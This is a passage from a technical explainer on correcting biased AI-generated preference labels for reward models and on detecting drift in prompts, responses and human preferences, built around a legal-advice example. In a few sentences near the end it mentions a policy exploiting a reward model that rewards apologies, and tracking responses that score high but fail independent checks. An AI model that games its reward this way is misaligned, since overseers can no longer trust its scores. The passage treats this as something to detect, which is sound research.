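Suppose lawyers have labeled 100 pairs and 900 have only predictions, so the multiplier is 10. The chat reward model gives the tenant's long answer a probability of 0.8, and a lawyer rejects it. The target is 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. If the lawyer had chosen the long answer, the target would have been 2.8. Neither target is a possible probability, but the average target over all the pairs is correct. If all 1,000 pairs are like this one and four lawyers in five prefer the short answer, the average target is −5.2 for labeled pairs and 0.8 for the rest. The overall average is 0.1 × (−5.2) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is the share of lawyers who prefer the long answer.

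The drawback is higher variance. The gradient for a pair is the student's probability minus the target, so with a target of −7.2, a student at 0.8 has a gradient of 8.0 on the rejected answer, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary human label. A lawyer's labeling mistake also has ten times the usual effect. The gradient never falls below 7.2, whereas with an ordinary label it shrinks to zero as the student comes to agree, so a flexible model could keep widening the score gap on that pair indefinitely. The theory behind DeDPO avoids this by assuming that score gaps are bounded, but a developer would need to limit training in some way.

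Pham and colleagues reduce these swings by putting equal numbers of labeled and unlabeled pairs in each batch. The multiplier is then 2, and the target in the example is −0.8. But human-labeled pairs now appear more often, so training depends on them as much as before.

### What DeDPO gained with images

The main experiments used 5,000 pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of users' choices on an image-generation website. Human labels were available for 1,250 pairs, and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, labeled the rest. Its labels matched human ones on about 83% of pairs, but it tended to undervalue photorealism. The table gives PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like an image, for two generators.

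| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 predicted, pooled | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 predicted, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Pooling gained almost nothing over the 1,250 human labels alone, while the correction matched the score from four times as many human labels. The differences are small but many times larger than the variation between random seeds. However, PickScore was trained on choices from the same website, and Pham and colleagues also used it to select the 5,000 pairs. With randomly selected pairs, the correction still beat pooling, by 0.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.01 for another generator.

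A blind comparison with about 20 human raters supports a modest gain. Excluding ties, the raters preferred the corrected model over the pooled one in 57.3% of comparisons for visual quality and 54.1% overall. The difference in how well images followed the prompt was not significant. Overall, the raters slightly preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one.

The correction helps more when there is more bias to remove. On a second dataset, where Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people about 93% of the time, the correction raised PickScore by only 0.02 to 0.03.

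Adding more predicted labels also had limited value. With 1,250 human labels, the corrected model improved slightly up to 38,800 unlabeled pairs and was worse at 98,800. Pham and colleagues added pairs in order of PickScore, so the later ones were of lower quality and resembled the labeled pairs less, which breaks the assumption that both sets come from the same source. That mismatch can't be the only cause of the decline, because a model trained entirely on human labels also got worse as the pool grew.

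### When the teacher has already seen the human labels

The correction works only if the teacher did not learn from the human labels used to check it. Suppose the company fine-tunes its judge on the lawyers' 200 labels until it reproduces them all. The judge then picks the short answer in 62% of those pairs, as the lawyers did, but it might still pick it in 75% of the other 10,000. The measured bias is 62 − 62 = 0, so the "corrected" estimate stays at 75%. In DeDPO's formula, z − g is zero on every labeled pair, so the target is just the teacher's prediction.

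Pham and colleagues tested this by using the image model's own predictions as labels. Pooling them with the human labels gave a PickScore of 21.79, and correcting them gave 21.84. This gain of 0.05 is much smaller than the 0.20 gained with Qwen2.5-VL, an outside labeler. They attribute the smaller gain to the reuse of human labels. However, the model's own labels were 95% accurate by the end of training, so there was little left to correct. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A clearer test would compare two equally accurate labelers, only one of them trained on the human labels used for the correction.

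The simplest precaution is to train the teacher on 100 of the lawyers' labels and use the other 100 for the correction, but then each task gets only half the data. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this waste by rotating the split:

1. Divide the 200 labeled pairs into ten groups of 20.
2. Train ten teachers, each on a different set of nine groups.
3. Have every teacher predict labels for all 10,000 unlabeled pairs, and average the predictions.
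4. Have each teacher predict the 20 labels it did not train on, and compare those predictions with the lawyers' choices.
5. Subtract the average difference from the average prediction.

Each human label helps train nine of the teachers and measure the bias of the tenth. Each teacher's bias is measured on pairs it wasn't trained on, and it wasn't trained on the unlabeled pairs either, so the final estimate is unbiased. Zrnic and Candès used the method to estimate deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images and as few as 319 field-checked labels. The method gave narrower margins of error than splitting the labels once, and its results depended less on how they divided the data.

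*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the same rotation, known as cross-fitting, because evaluating a predictor on its own training labels biases the correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that with enough labels, cross-fitting gives about the same variance as a fixed outside teacher of the same quality, provided the teachers trained on different groups make nearly the same predictions. Ten judges fine-tuned on only 180 labels each might not agree that closely.

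*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns about leakage between groups. For example, if lawyers compared several answers to the same tenant's question, all those pairs should go in one group. Otherwise a teacher could learn the label of a test pair from a related training pair.

Training ten large reward models is expensive. The company can avoid it by using the original chat reward model or judge as the teacher, since neither was trained on the lawyers' labels. But if the company rewrites the judge's instructions to fit the 200 labels, it must not measure the judge's bias on those same labels, because fitting the instructions is also a form of training.

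### Accepting some bias for less variance

An unbiased loss is not always the most accurate one. With ten human labels and a teacher that is nearly right, the correction may add more error than it removes. ABC-Align, which Frankel and colleagues released in September 2026, lets some of the teacher's bias through when that lowers the total error. It combines three gradients at each training step:

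gradient = a × human labels + b × predicted labels on unlabeled pairs + (1 − a − b) × predicted labels on labeled pairs

Setting a to 1 gives prediction-powered training with λ = b. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model learns only from the teacher. In general, the bias that remains is (1 − a)B, where B is the size of the difference between the average gradients from predicted and human labels. If unlabeled pairs are plentiful, the best weight on the human labels is

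a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here S is the variance in the human-label gradient that the teacher's labels can't account for. A more biased teacher raises a*, as do more human labels. For B² = 0.01 and S = 1, the formula gives these weights and mean squared errors:

| Human labels | Weight a* | Error, predicted labels only | Error, unbiased correction | Error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | 0.0091 |
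| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

With 10 human labels, the best mix is close to using only the teacher's predicted labels, and with 1,000 it is close to the unbiased correction. Mixing helps most in between, where the two sources of error are about equal.

In practice, nobody knows B, so the company has to estimate it. Squaring the difference between the human and predicted gradients gives an estimate that is too high, because it includes random noise in the human labels as well as bias. Frankel and colleagues avoid this by splitting the labeled pairs in two, measuring the difference in each half and multiplying the two results. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out, while a real bias appears in both. For reward models, they use a related split to adjust a and b after every step.

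The theory treats each step's n labels as a fresh random sample. A company with only 100 labels would reuse them, so their errors would persist from step to step. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to how the weights should change than as a way to calculate them for a small dataset.

### ABC-Align's reward models

Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on the Skywork preference dataset of about 80,000 pairs. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only its scoring layer. They kept the original labels for a small share of pairs and treated those labels as human. For the rest, they simulated a teacher by reversing some of the original labels at random.

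In the hardest test, 1% of pairs kept their human labels and the teacher mislabeled 20% of the rest. ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs. PP-SSL, an unbiased method that tunes λ during training, reached 70%, and training on the human labels alone reached 64%. The teacher's errors were random, so the test doesn't measure how well ABC-Align handles label bias.

A second experiment used real reward models as teachers, with human labels for 5% of the pairs. The teachers' errors were concentrated on features such as length and formatting.

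| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2-large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

ABC-Align did best with every teacher. With the two weakest, pooling did worse than training on the human labels alone. The last row is hard to explain. A teacher that is right half the time should add no information about people's preferences, and PP-SSL gained nothing with it, but ABC-Align gained five points. The extra labels may have kept the model from overfitting to the human ones, or the gain may be variation between training runs. Either way, the information in the teacher's labels can't account for all of ABC-Align's advantage in this table.

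Another test suggests that some of the advantage over PP-SSL comes from how PP-SSL sets its weight. With human labels for 5% of pairs and 10% of the teacher's labels reversed, PP-SSL reached about 64%. With λ fixed at about 0.6 instead, the method remained unbiased and reached 67%. ABC-Align reached 68%, and the best fixed mix of human and predicted labels reached 69%. In this setting, allowing some bias added only about two points over the best unbiased version.

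The gains did carry over to other benchmarks. With the same settings, ABC-Align scored 8.0 points higher on RewardBench than training on the human labels alone and 2.2 points higher than PP-SSL.

### How many human labels the correction needs

The theories behind DeDPO and ABC-Align seem to contradict each other. Pham and colleagues proved that the squared error in DeDPO's score gaps shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(n + N), even if the teacher is badly biased. Frankel and colleagues proved that an unbiased gradient has a variance of at least S/n, however many predicted labels are used. With 100 human labels and a million predicted ones, the first result seems to imply an error 10,000 times smaller than the minimum in the second.

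DeDPO's guarantee requires a fixed upper limit on the multiplier (n + N)/n, where n is the number of human labels and N is the number of predicted ones, so the share of human-labeled pairs can't shrink toward zero. If that share stays at 10%, n + N is always 10n, and an error that shrinks with the total number of labels is also shrinking with the number of human labels. To maintain that share, the company would have to collect one more human label for every nine predicted ones.

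The guarantee gets weaker if only the number of predicted labels increases. The main part of the error limit is proportional to the square of the multiplier, ((n + N)/n)², divided by the total number of pairs, n + N, where n is the number of human labels. With 100 human labels, this value is 100/1,000 = 0.1 for 1,000 pairs and 10,000/10,000 = 1 for 10,000 pairs. Because this is only an upper limit, the actual error may not grow tenfold, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to fall.

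Predicted labels may not reduce the error of an unbiased method. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, apply a similar correction to reward models. They first train a more flexible preference model, then use it to label new responses from the policy. They prove that with enough data, this lowers the variance only if the reward model or the Bradley-Terry formula can't fully describe people's preferences.

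This follows from the gradient. If the reward model is exactly right, its predicted probability on each pair equals the share of people who would choose A, so the expected gradient is zero on every pair and averaging over more pairs removes no variation. The remaining variation comes from people disagreeing about the same pair, and no teacher can predict which of them will label it. If the reward model is too simple, its errors differ from one kind of pair to another, and more pairs help to balance them. Real reward models are usually too simple, since people's preferences can even be circular. In the experiments on Anthropic's data, judges preferred the corrected method's responses to those of nine alternatives in 53% to 98% of comparisons.

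The legal company should choose its method based on the teacher's bias. The chat reward model favors long, confident answers, which makes B large, so even ABC-Align would soon put most of its weight on the lawyers' labels. If the teacher were instead a judge whose labels nearly matched the lawyers', ABC-Align could rely on predicted labels for longer.

### Human labels for another model's responses

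Lawyers may have compared answers from last year's assistant, while the company needs a reward model for answers from the current one. The difference L_N^f − L_n^f is then no longer zero on average, because the two sets contain different kinds of answers. The judge's bias on the old answers may also differ from its bias on the new ones.

Xia and colleagues handle this in DB-DPO, which they released in February 2026 and revised in December. They weight each human-labeled pair by how much more likely the current model is to write it:

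w = (p_new(A) / p_old(A)) × (p_new(B) / p_old(B))

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models write each answer. The weight applies only to the correction term, L_n − L_n^f.

Suppose the old assistant wrote long answers half the time and the new one writes them 80% of the time. A pair of long answers gets a weight of (0.8/0.5)² = 2.56, a mixed pair gets 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and a pair of short answers gets 0.4² = 0.16. The average weight is 1, and the quarter of pairs with two long answers has 64% of the total weight. By the standard formula for effective sample size, 200 labels with these weights give about as much precision as 108 equally weighted ones. If the new assistant writes some kind of answer that the old one never did, weighting can't make up for the missing comparisons.

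Real answers cause more extreme weights, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the ratio for that answer is about 130. A pair of two such answers would have a weight of about 17,000. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues instead estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sources of pairs.

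The error bound has three parts. The first shrinks with more predicted labels and the second with more human labels. The third depends on the product of the error in the weights and the square root of the teacher's disagreement rate. More labels reduce this part only if they improve the weights. A more accurate teacher also reduces it, because the wrong weights then have less bias to distort.

In the test closest to the legal case, Xia and colleagues gave a judge an artificial preference for longer summaries. A different model, Claude Haiku 5.5, supplied the target labels in place of people, and the judge agreed with those labels on 63.1% of pairs. The table shows how often Haiku preferred the trained policy's summary to a reference summary, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points.

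| Share of pairs with target labels | Pooled | Corrected and weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| 20% | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| 30% | 72.5 | 76.3 |

With target labels for every pair, the win rate was 81.6%. A second judge, not used in training, also preferred the corrected policies, but with 5% target labels the difference was only 0.4 points.

Most of the improvement came from the correction rather than the estimated weights. At 20%, setting the weights to 1 gave 74.0%, and using the estimated weights gave 74.6%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The main comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on the target labels, so it shows that correcting the predicted labels is better than pooling them, but not that adding them helped.

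### When the people who give feedback are not typical

Xia and colleagues' weights correct for differences in the answers, but not in the prompts or the people. Their theory assumes that both sets of pairs have the same mix of prompts and that the human labels reflect the preferences the company wants. Feedback from a product often meets neither condition.

A difference in questions is easier to correct. If tenants ask about both deposits and repairs but mostly rate the deposit answers, the company can give the rated repair pairs more weight, as it does when measuring accuracy on selected pairs. DeDPO's theory covers this case by replacing the fixed multiplier with the inverse of each pair's probability of getting a label. If the company has to estimate those probabilities, the remaining error depends on the product of the error in the probabilities and the error in the teacher's predictions,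 so it is small if either set of estimates is accurate enough.

It is much harder to correct for a difference in preferences between people who give feedback and people who don't. Suppose half of all users prefer the short answer, and 30% of them give feedback, compared with 10% of those who prefer the long one. The short answer will win in 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 75% of the feedback. If the teacher predicts 55% on both rated and unrated pairs, the correction is 55 − 75 = −20 points, and the corrected estimate is 75%. The correction therefore increases the error from 5 points to 25.

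DeDPO's guarantee assumes that, for any given pair, whether someone labels it is unrelated to which answer they prefer, so it doesn't cover this case. The company can't tell from the feedback alone whether that assumption is true. If it knows that landlords respond more often than tenants, it can weight the two groups to match its users, but this works only if the landlords who respond have the same preferences as those who don't. Asking a random sample of users to compare answers, and following up with those who don't reply, would give better evidence.

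Pham and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with Pick-a-Pic. Its labels come from people who chose to use an image-generation website, and their tastes may not match those of other users. Correcting Qwen2.5-VL's labels with this data therefore moves the image generator toward that community's preferences. The separate raters also preferred the corrected images, which suggests that some of those preferences are more widely shared.

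A representative sample of users can still be the wrong source of human labels. Tenants, for example, may share the chat raters' taste for confident answers. If they do, and the company uses their ratings to correct a judge that already agrees with lawyers, the correction will remove that agreement as if it were bias.

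## When prompts, responses or preferences change

A reward model that matches lawyers' choices at launch can be out of date six months later because the prompts, the responses or the lawyers' preferences have changed. The prompts change if a new rent law passes and tenants who used to ask about deposits start asking about rent caps. The responses change if the company replaces its policy with a newer model that answers the old questions in numbered steps with links to statutes. Preferences can change even when the questions and answers stay the same. For example, if a court fines an advice service because its heavily qualified answer led a tenant to miss a deadline, lawyers who used to prefer cautious answers may begin to prefer ones that name a date.

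New prompts and responses can give the reward model pairs unlike those in its training data, while a change in preferences changes which label is correct for pairs it has already seen. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a 2025 paper on data streams, uses the term virtual drift for a change in the inputs and real drift for a change in the correct labels.

### New responses usually do more damage than new prompts

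In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small English reward model on summaries that people had compared. They machine-translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Translation should rarely change which summary is better. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

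| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with only 2 for translating the prompts. One likely reason is that both responses share a prompt, so an error in processing the prompt tends to shift both scores together, and the shift cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The model may also have relied little on the prompts, since its accuracy fell less than expected even when LeVine and colleagues made them completely random.

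This suggests that the legal company should check its reward model whenever the company replaces the policy model. But rent-cap questions may be harder than translated prompts, because judging the answers requires knowing a new law.

Responses also change during reinforcement learning, as the policy moves away from the one that wrote the labeled pairs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model on the original labels, with more weight on responses that the current policy is likely to write. DB-DPO's weights follow the same principle. This retraining improved results on summarization and chat, but it requires the original policy's probability for every labeled response.

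*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead updates the reward model using the policy's internal states. In one example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy's internal states differed clearly between responses that exploited this and normal responses.

A reward can stay reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy against a calibrated judge and compared the rewards for all 25,600 sampled answers with an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. But 100 steps is a short run, and the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed came only after long training.

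### When the unlabeled responses come from unfamiliar models

The responses that a company uses for predicted labels can also come from different models than the labeled responses. *PerSPL*, the method for personalized reward models, includes a controlled test of this. The labeled pairs contained responses from six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The unlabeled responses at first came from the same six models, and the experiment gradually replaced them with responses from Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo. Training on labeled pairs alone gave 81.49% accuracy. The table shows the gain from adding predicted labels, in percentage points.

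| Unlabeled responses from unfamiliar models | Gain, all users | Gain, users in the main training | Gain, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.21 | 4.25 | 2.17 |
| 25% | 3.07 | 4.13 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.14 | 3.24 | 1.05 |
| 75% | 1.22 | 2.27 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.66 | 1.54 | −0.21 |

With only unfamiliar responses, the overall gain was still positive (95% interval 0.10 to 1.18), but all of it came from users included in the main training.

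The experiment used only two unfamiliar models and simulated its users from weighted mixtures of ten reward models. It also reversed a fifth of the labels at random, because accuracy with clean labels left little room for improvement. As the share of unfamiliar responses rose, the number of models producing the responses fell from six to two, so less variety may explain some of the lost gain. The test pairs stayed the same throughout, so the results measure how useful unfamiliar responses were for training, not how accurately the reward model judged them.

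### Adapting in small steps

A model may be able to adapt to a large change in a domain by retraining on its own labels in stages. Suppose good examples are at 1, bad ones are at −1, and a classifier labels everything above 0 as good. If every example moves up by 0.8, to 1.8 and −0.2, the old cutoff still labels them all correctly. Training on those labels moves the cutoff to the new midpoint, 0.8. After another move of 0.8, the examples are at 2.6 and 0.6, and the new cutoff is right again. The original cutoff would have labeled both groups good, and training on those labels would not have corrected the error.

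In gradual self-training, a model predicts labels for the next domain in a sequence, trains on them, and repeats the process with the one after it. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) tested this on recognizing handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees and on classifying the gender of students in school portraits. The portrait model had labels for photographs from 1905 to 1935, and the test photographs were from 1969 to 1973. The table shows accuracy in the final domain.

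| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final domain only | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabeled images together | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The intermediate images have to be partly rotated themselves. When Kumar and colleagues instead mixed a growing share of fully rotated digits into the upright ones, accuracy was only 33.5%. The legal company would create a similar mixture by adding more and more tenancy questions to general chat. A more gradual path might go from everyday complaints to refund disputes and then to tenancy.

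The method also worked best with hard labels. In a separate run on the digits, accuracy was 83.8% with hard labels and 44.1% with soft ones. As with reward models, an exact copy of the teacher already matches the soft labels, so training on them doesn't change it.

### How errors accumulate over the steps

Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on the final loss after T steps:

final loss ≤ β^(T+1) × (starting loss + sampling error), where β = 2 / (1 − ρR)

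Here ρ is the farthest that examples move in one step, and 1/R is the margin that the classifier keeps between the examples and its cutoff. The proof assumes that a linear classifier can separate most examples in every domain, that each move is smaller than the margin, and that the proportion of each label stays constant. If each move is a fifth of the margin, β is 2.5. With a starting loss of 0.001 and unlimited unlabeled data, the loss is at most 0.039 after three steps and 0.61 after six. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the actual loss grows exponentially.

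He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a limit that grows much more slowly. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

final error ≤ starting error + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

where Δ is the average distance between neighboring domains and n is the number of unlabeled examples in each. The proof assumes that small changes in an input have only a limited effect on the model's output and the loss. TΔ is the total distance, and T/√n is the error added by learning from predicted labels at every step. With twice as many steps, the company would need four times as many examples per domain to keep that term the same.

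The margin argument explains why small steps help. This limit doesn't, because on a direct path TΔ is the same for one jump as for ten steps. In He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on digits rotated by 45 degrees rose from 50.3% with no intermediate domains to 61.6% with two and 75.5% with four. On the portraits, four intermediate domains raised accuracy from 73.3% to 82.0%.

Adding artificial domains, generated by interpolating between the real ones, raised accuracy on the digits from 75.5% to as much as 86.4% when there were four real intermediate domains. It slightly lowered accuracy when there were none.

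Researchers are still developing the method. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) aims to make the move between domains smoother. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that a single intermediate domain helped most when it was about halfway along a 60-degree rotation. But there appears to be no published test of gradual self-training on a reward model, so its value for preference labels is unknown.

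It may also not solve the legal company's original problem. To build their artificial domains, He and colleagues assume that examples with the same features have the same correct labels in every domain. The questions change gradually from chat to tenancy, but the teacher still applies the chat raters' standards at every step.

### Why unlabeled data can't reveal a change in preferences

Suppose a reward model always picks the long answer from each pair of answers to tenants' questions. If four in five lawyers prefer the long answer in every pair, the model matches 80% of individual lawyers' labels. If four in five prefer the short answer instead, the same model matches 20% of the labels on the same questions and answers.

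Without labels, the company sees only the questions, the answers and the model's outputs, which are the same in both worlds. Any monitor that uses only this information will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both. If it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when preferences haven't changed, it will also detect a reversal only 5% of the time. The model's true accuracy differs by 60 points between the two worlds, so any single estimate of it must be wrong by at least 30 points in one of them.

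*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved the general result that unlabeled data can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy in a new domain only if other assumptions already determine the correct labels there. The paper also proposed a method for cases where such assumptions are reasonable. Suppose a reward model is right on 74% of chat pairs. The method finds the confidence level that 74% of chat pairs exceed. If 65% of legal pairs exceed it, the method predicts 65% accuracy on legal pairs. In tests on images and text, its predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but it would give the same prediction in both of the lawyers' worlds.

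In practice, a change in preferences may show up in what people write. Tenants might start adding "just tell me the date" to their questions, or lawyers might edit the assistant's answers differently. The company could detect such changes if it collects that text. The argument applies when everything the company records stays the same.

### Real change and inconsistent answers

People also give different answers to the same question when their preferences haven't changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the choice was difficult.

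Keswani and colleagues then trained a separate preference model for each participant. The models' error rate was 16 points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones. Some people may be harder to predict, but the least stable group's errors also increased with time since training in three of four tests. This suggests that some of their preferences, or the way they made decisions, had really changed.

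The legal company can separate the two effects by repeating pairs both within a session and months later. Suppose a lawyer accidentally gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Two answers to the same pair in one session will then differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If answers six months apart differ 30% of the time, the share c of pairs on which the lawyer's preference has reversed satisfies

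0.30 = 0.18(1 − c) + 0.82c

which gives c = 0.19. About a fifth of the preferences have changed, and the remaining disagreement is noise.

This doesn't tell the company which preference to follow. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have formed clearer views or may just have been tired, and their choices alone can't show which. The company should ask lawyers for reasons when they reverse an earlier choice, so that it can update the reward model for a good reason, such as a new court ruling, but not because a lawyer was tired.

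### Which monitors detect which changes

There seems to be little direct evidence on how to detect outdated reward models. The table below combines the argument about two worlds with LeVine and colleagues' results and is partly a matter of judgment.

| Monitor | New prompts | New responses | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of prompts, responses and scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Falling confidence | Sometimes | Often late | No |
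| Disagreement among models | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Fresh human labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Statistics such as topic, length and formatting are cheap to track. LeVine and colleagues also tested a measure that needs only the two scores:

−log(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

A random pair with translated responses looked more unusual by this measure than a random English pair 73% of the time, compared with 63% when only the prompts were translated. This is weak evidence about any single pair, but a company can average the measure over many pairs. If the values are roughly normal with equal spread, 73% corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be obvious in the average of 100 pairs. But the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so this measure can also change when the model's preferences are still correct.

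Confidence is a less reliable warning. When LeVine and colleagues randomly changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Confidence dropped to match accuracy only after the text was very unlike the training data. A new policy that writes fluent answers in an unfamiliar format may therefore get confident but wrong labels.

Disagreement among reward models can help identify pairs outside their training data, but models trained on similar comparisons may agree on the same mistake. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking disagreement alongside score distributions, rejection rates and responses that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks. Tracking those responses could also reveal that a policy is exploiting its reward model.

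An alarm from any of these monitors shows that the inputs look different, but the reward model may still be right about them. The usual response is to involve a person, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested for unfamiliar inputs. The company should also collect some labels when there is no alarm, because a change in preferences may not trigger one.

Small samples reveal only large changes. If the reward model's accuracy is about 75%, comparing 100 fresh labels from one month with 100 from another gives a margin of error of 12 percentage points on the difference. Recording how long each lawyer takes to choose may also help. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, models that learned from a few example comparisons did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of preferences, and adding response times made them more robust.

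### Relabeling, discarding and starting again

When accuracy falls, the company can find the cause by asking lawyers to relabel some old pairs and label some new ones. If the labels on the old pairs have changed by more than the usual noise, the lawyers' preferences have changed. Otherwise, the problem is more likely to be new prompts or responses.

When prompts or responses change, the old human labels are still correct for their pairs. The company should keep them and label a sample of the new pairs. Where the teacher is often wrong on that sample, the company should correct or replace the teacher and then predict those labels again.

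When preferences change, old human labels can be wrong too. One option is to give labels less weight as they age. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes research in which exponential weighting kept the loss caused by changing preferences within a proven limit, while ordinary DPO got worse.

Suppose the company collects 100 labels a month and multiplies the weight of older labels by γ each month. After many months, the labels have an effective sample size of 100 × (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). If preferences then change suddenly and the company collects three months of new labels, the old ones still have a share γ³ of the total weight:

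| γ | Effective sample size | Weight on old labels after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,900 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 900 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 13% |

Forgetting old labels faster speeds up adaptation but leaves fewer labels to learn from. It also discounts old labels that are still correct, such as labels about readability. If the company knows that a court ruling changed preferences about deadlines, it is better to relabel the pairs about deadlines and keep the other labels.

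*PEARL* (2026) studies this kind of selective forgetting, in which only some users' preferences change. In one simulation, 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds and then kept the new ones. By the tenth round, *PEARL* was 3.6 points ahead of a method that always chose the option with the highest current estimate. *PEARL* had explored more while preferences were changing, so it had better information once they settled. This is a reason for the legal company to buy more labels soon after a change instead of spreading them evenly over the year.

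If relabeling shows that preferences have reversed across most kinds of pairs, it makes sense to start again from human labels. The company should discard the old predicted labels and any teacher trained on the old preferences, since such a teacher may still predict those preferences with high confidence. The company can still use the questions and answers, because Wang and colleagues' method for preparing a reward model needs only unlabeled pairs.

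Later rounds should keep the new human labels in the training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that keeping real data in every round limits how much generative models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. Reward models may not behave the same way, but keeping the labels is an easy precaution.

The company also has to relabel its test set. Otherwise, a reward model that has correctly learned the lawyers' new preferences will appear less accurate than the outdated one, and the company may switch back.
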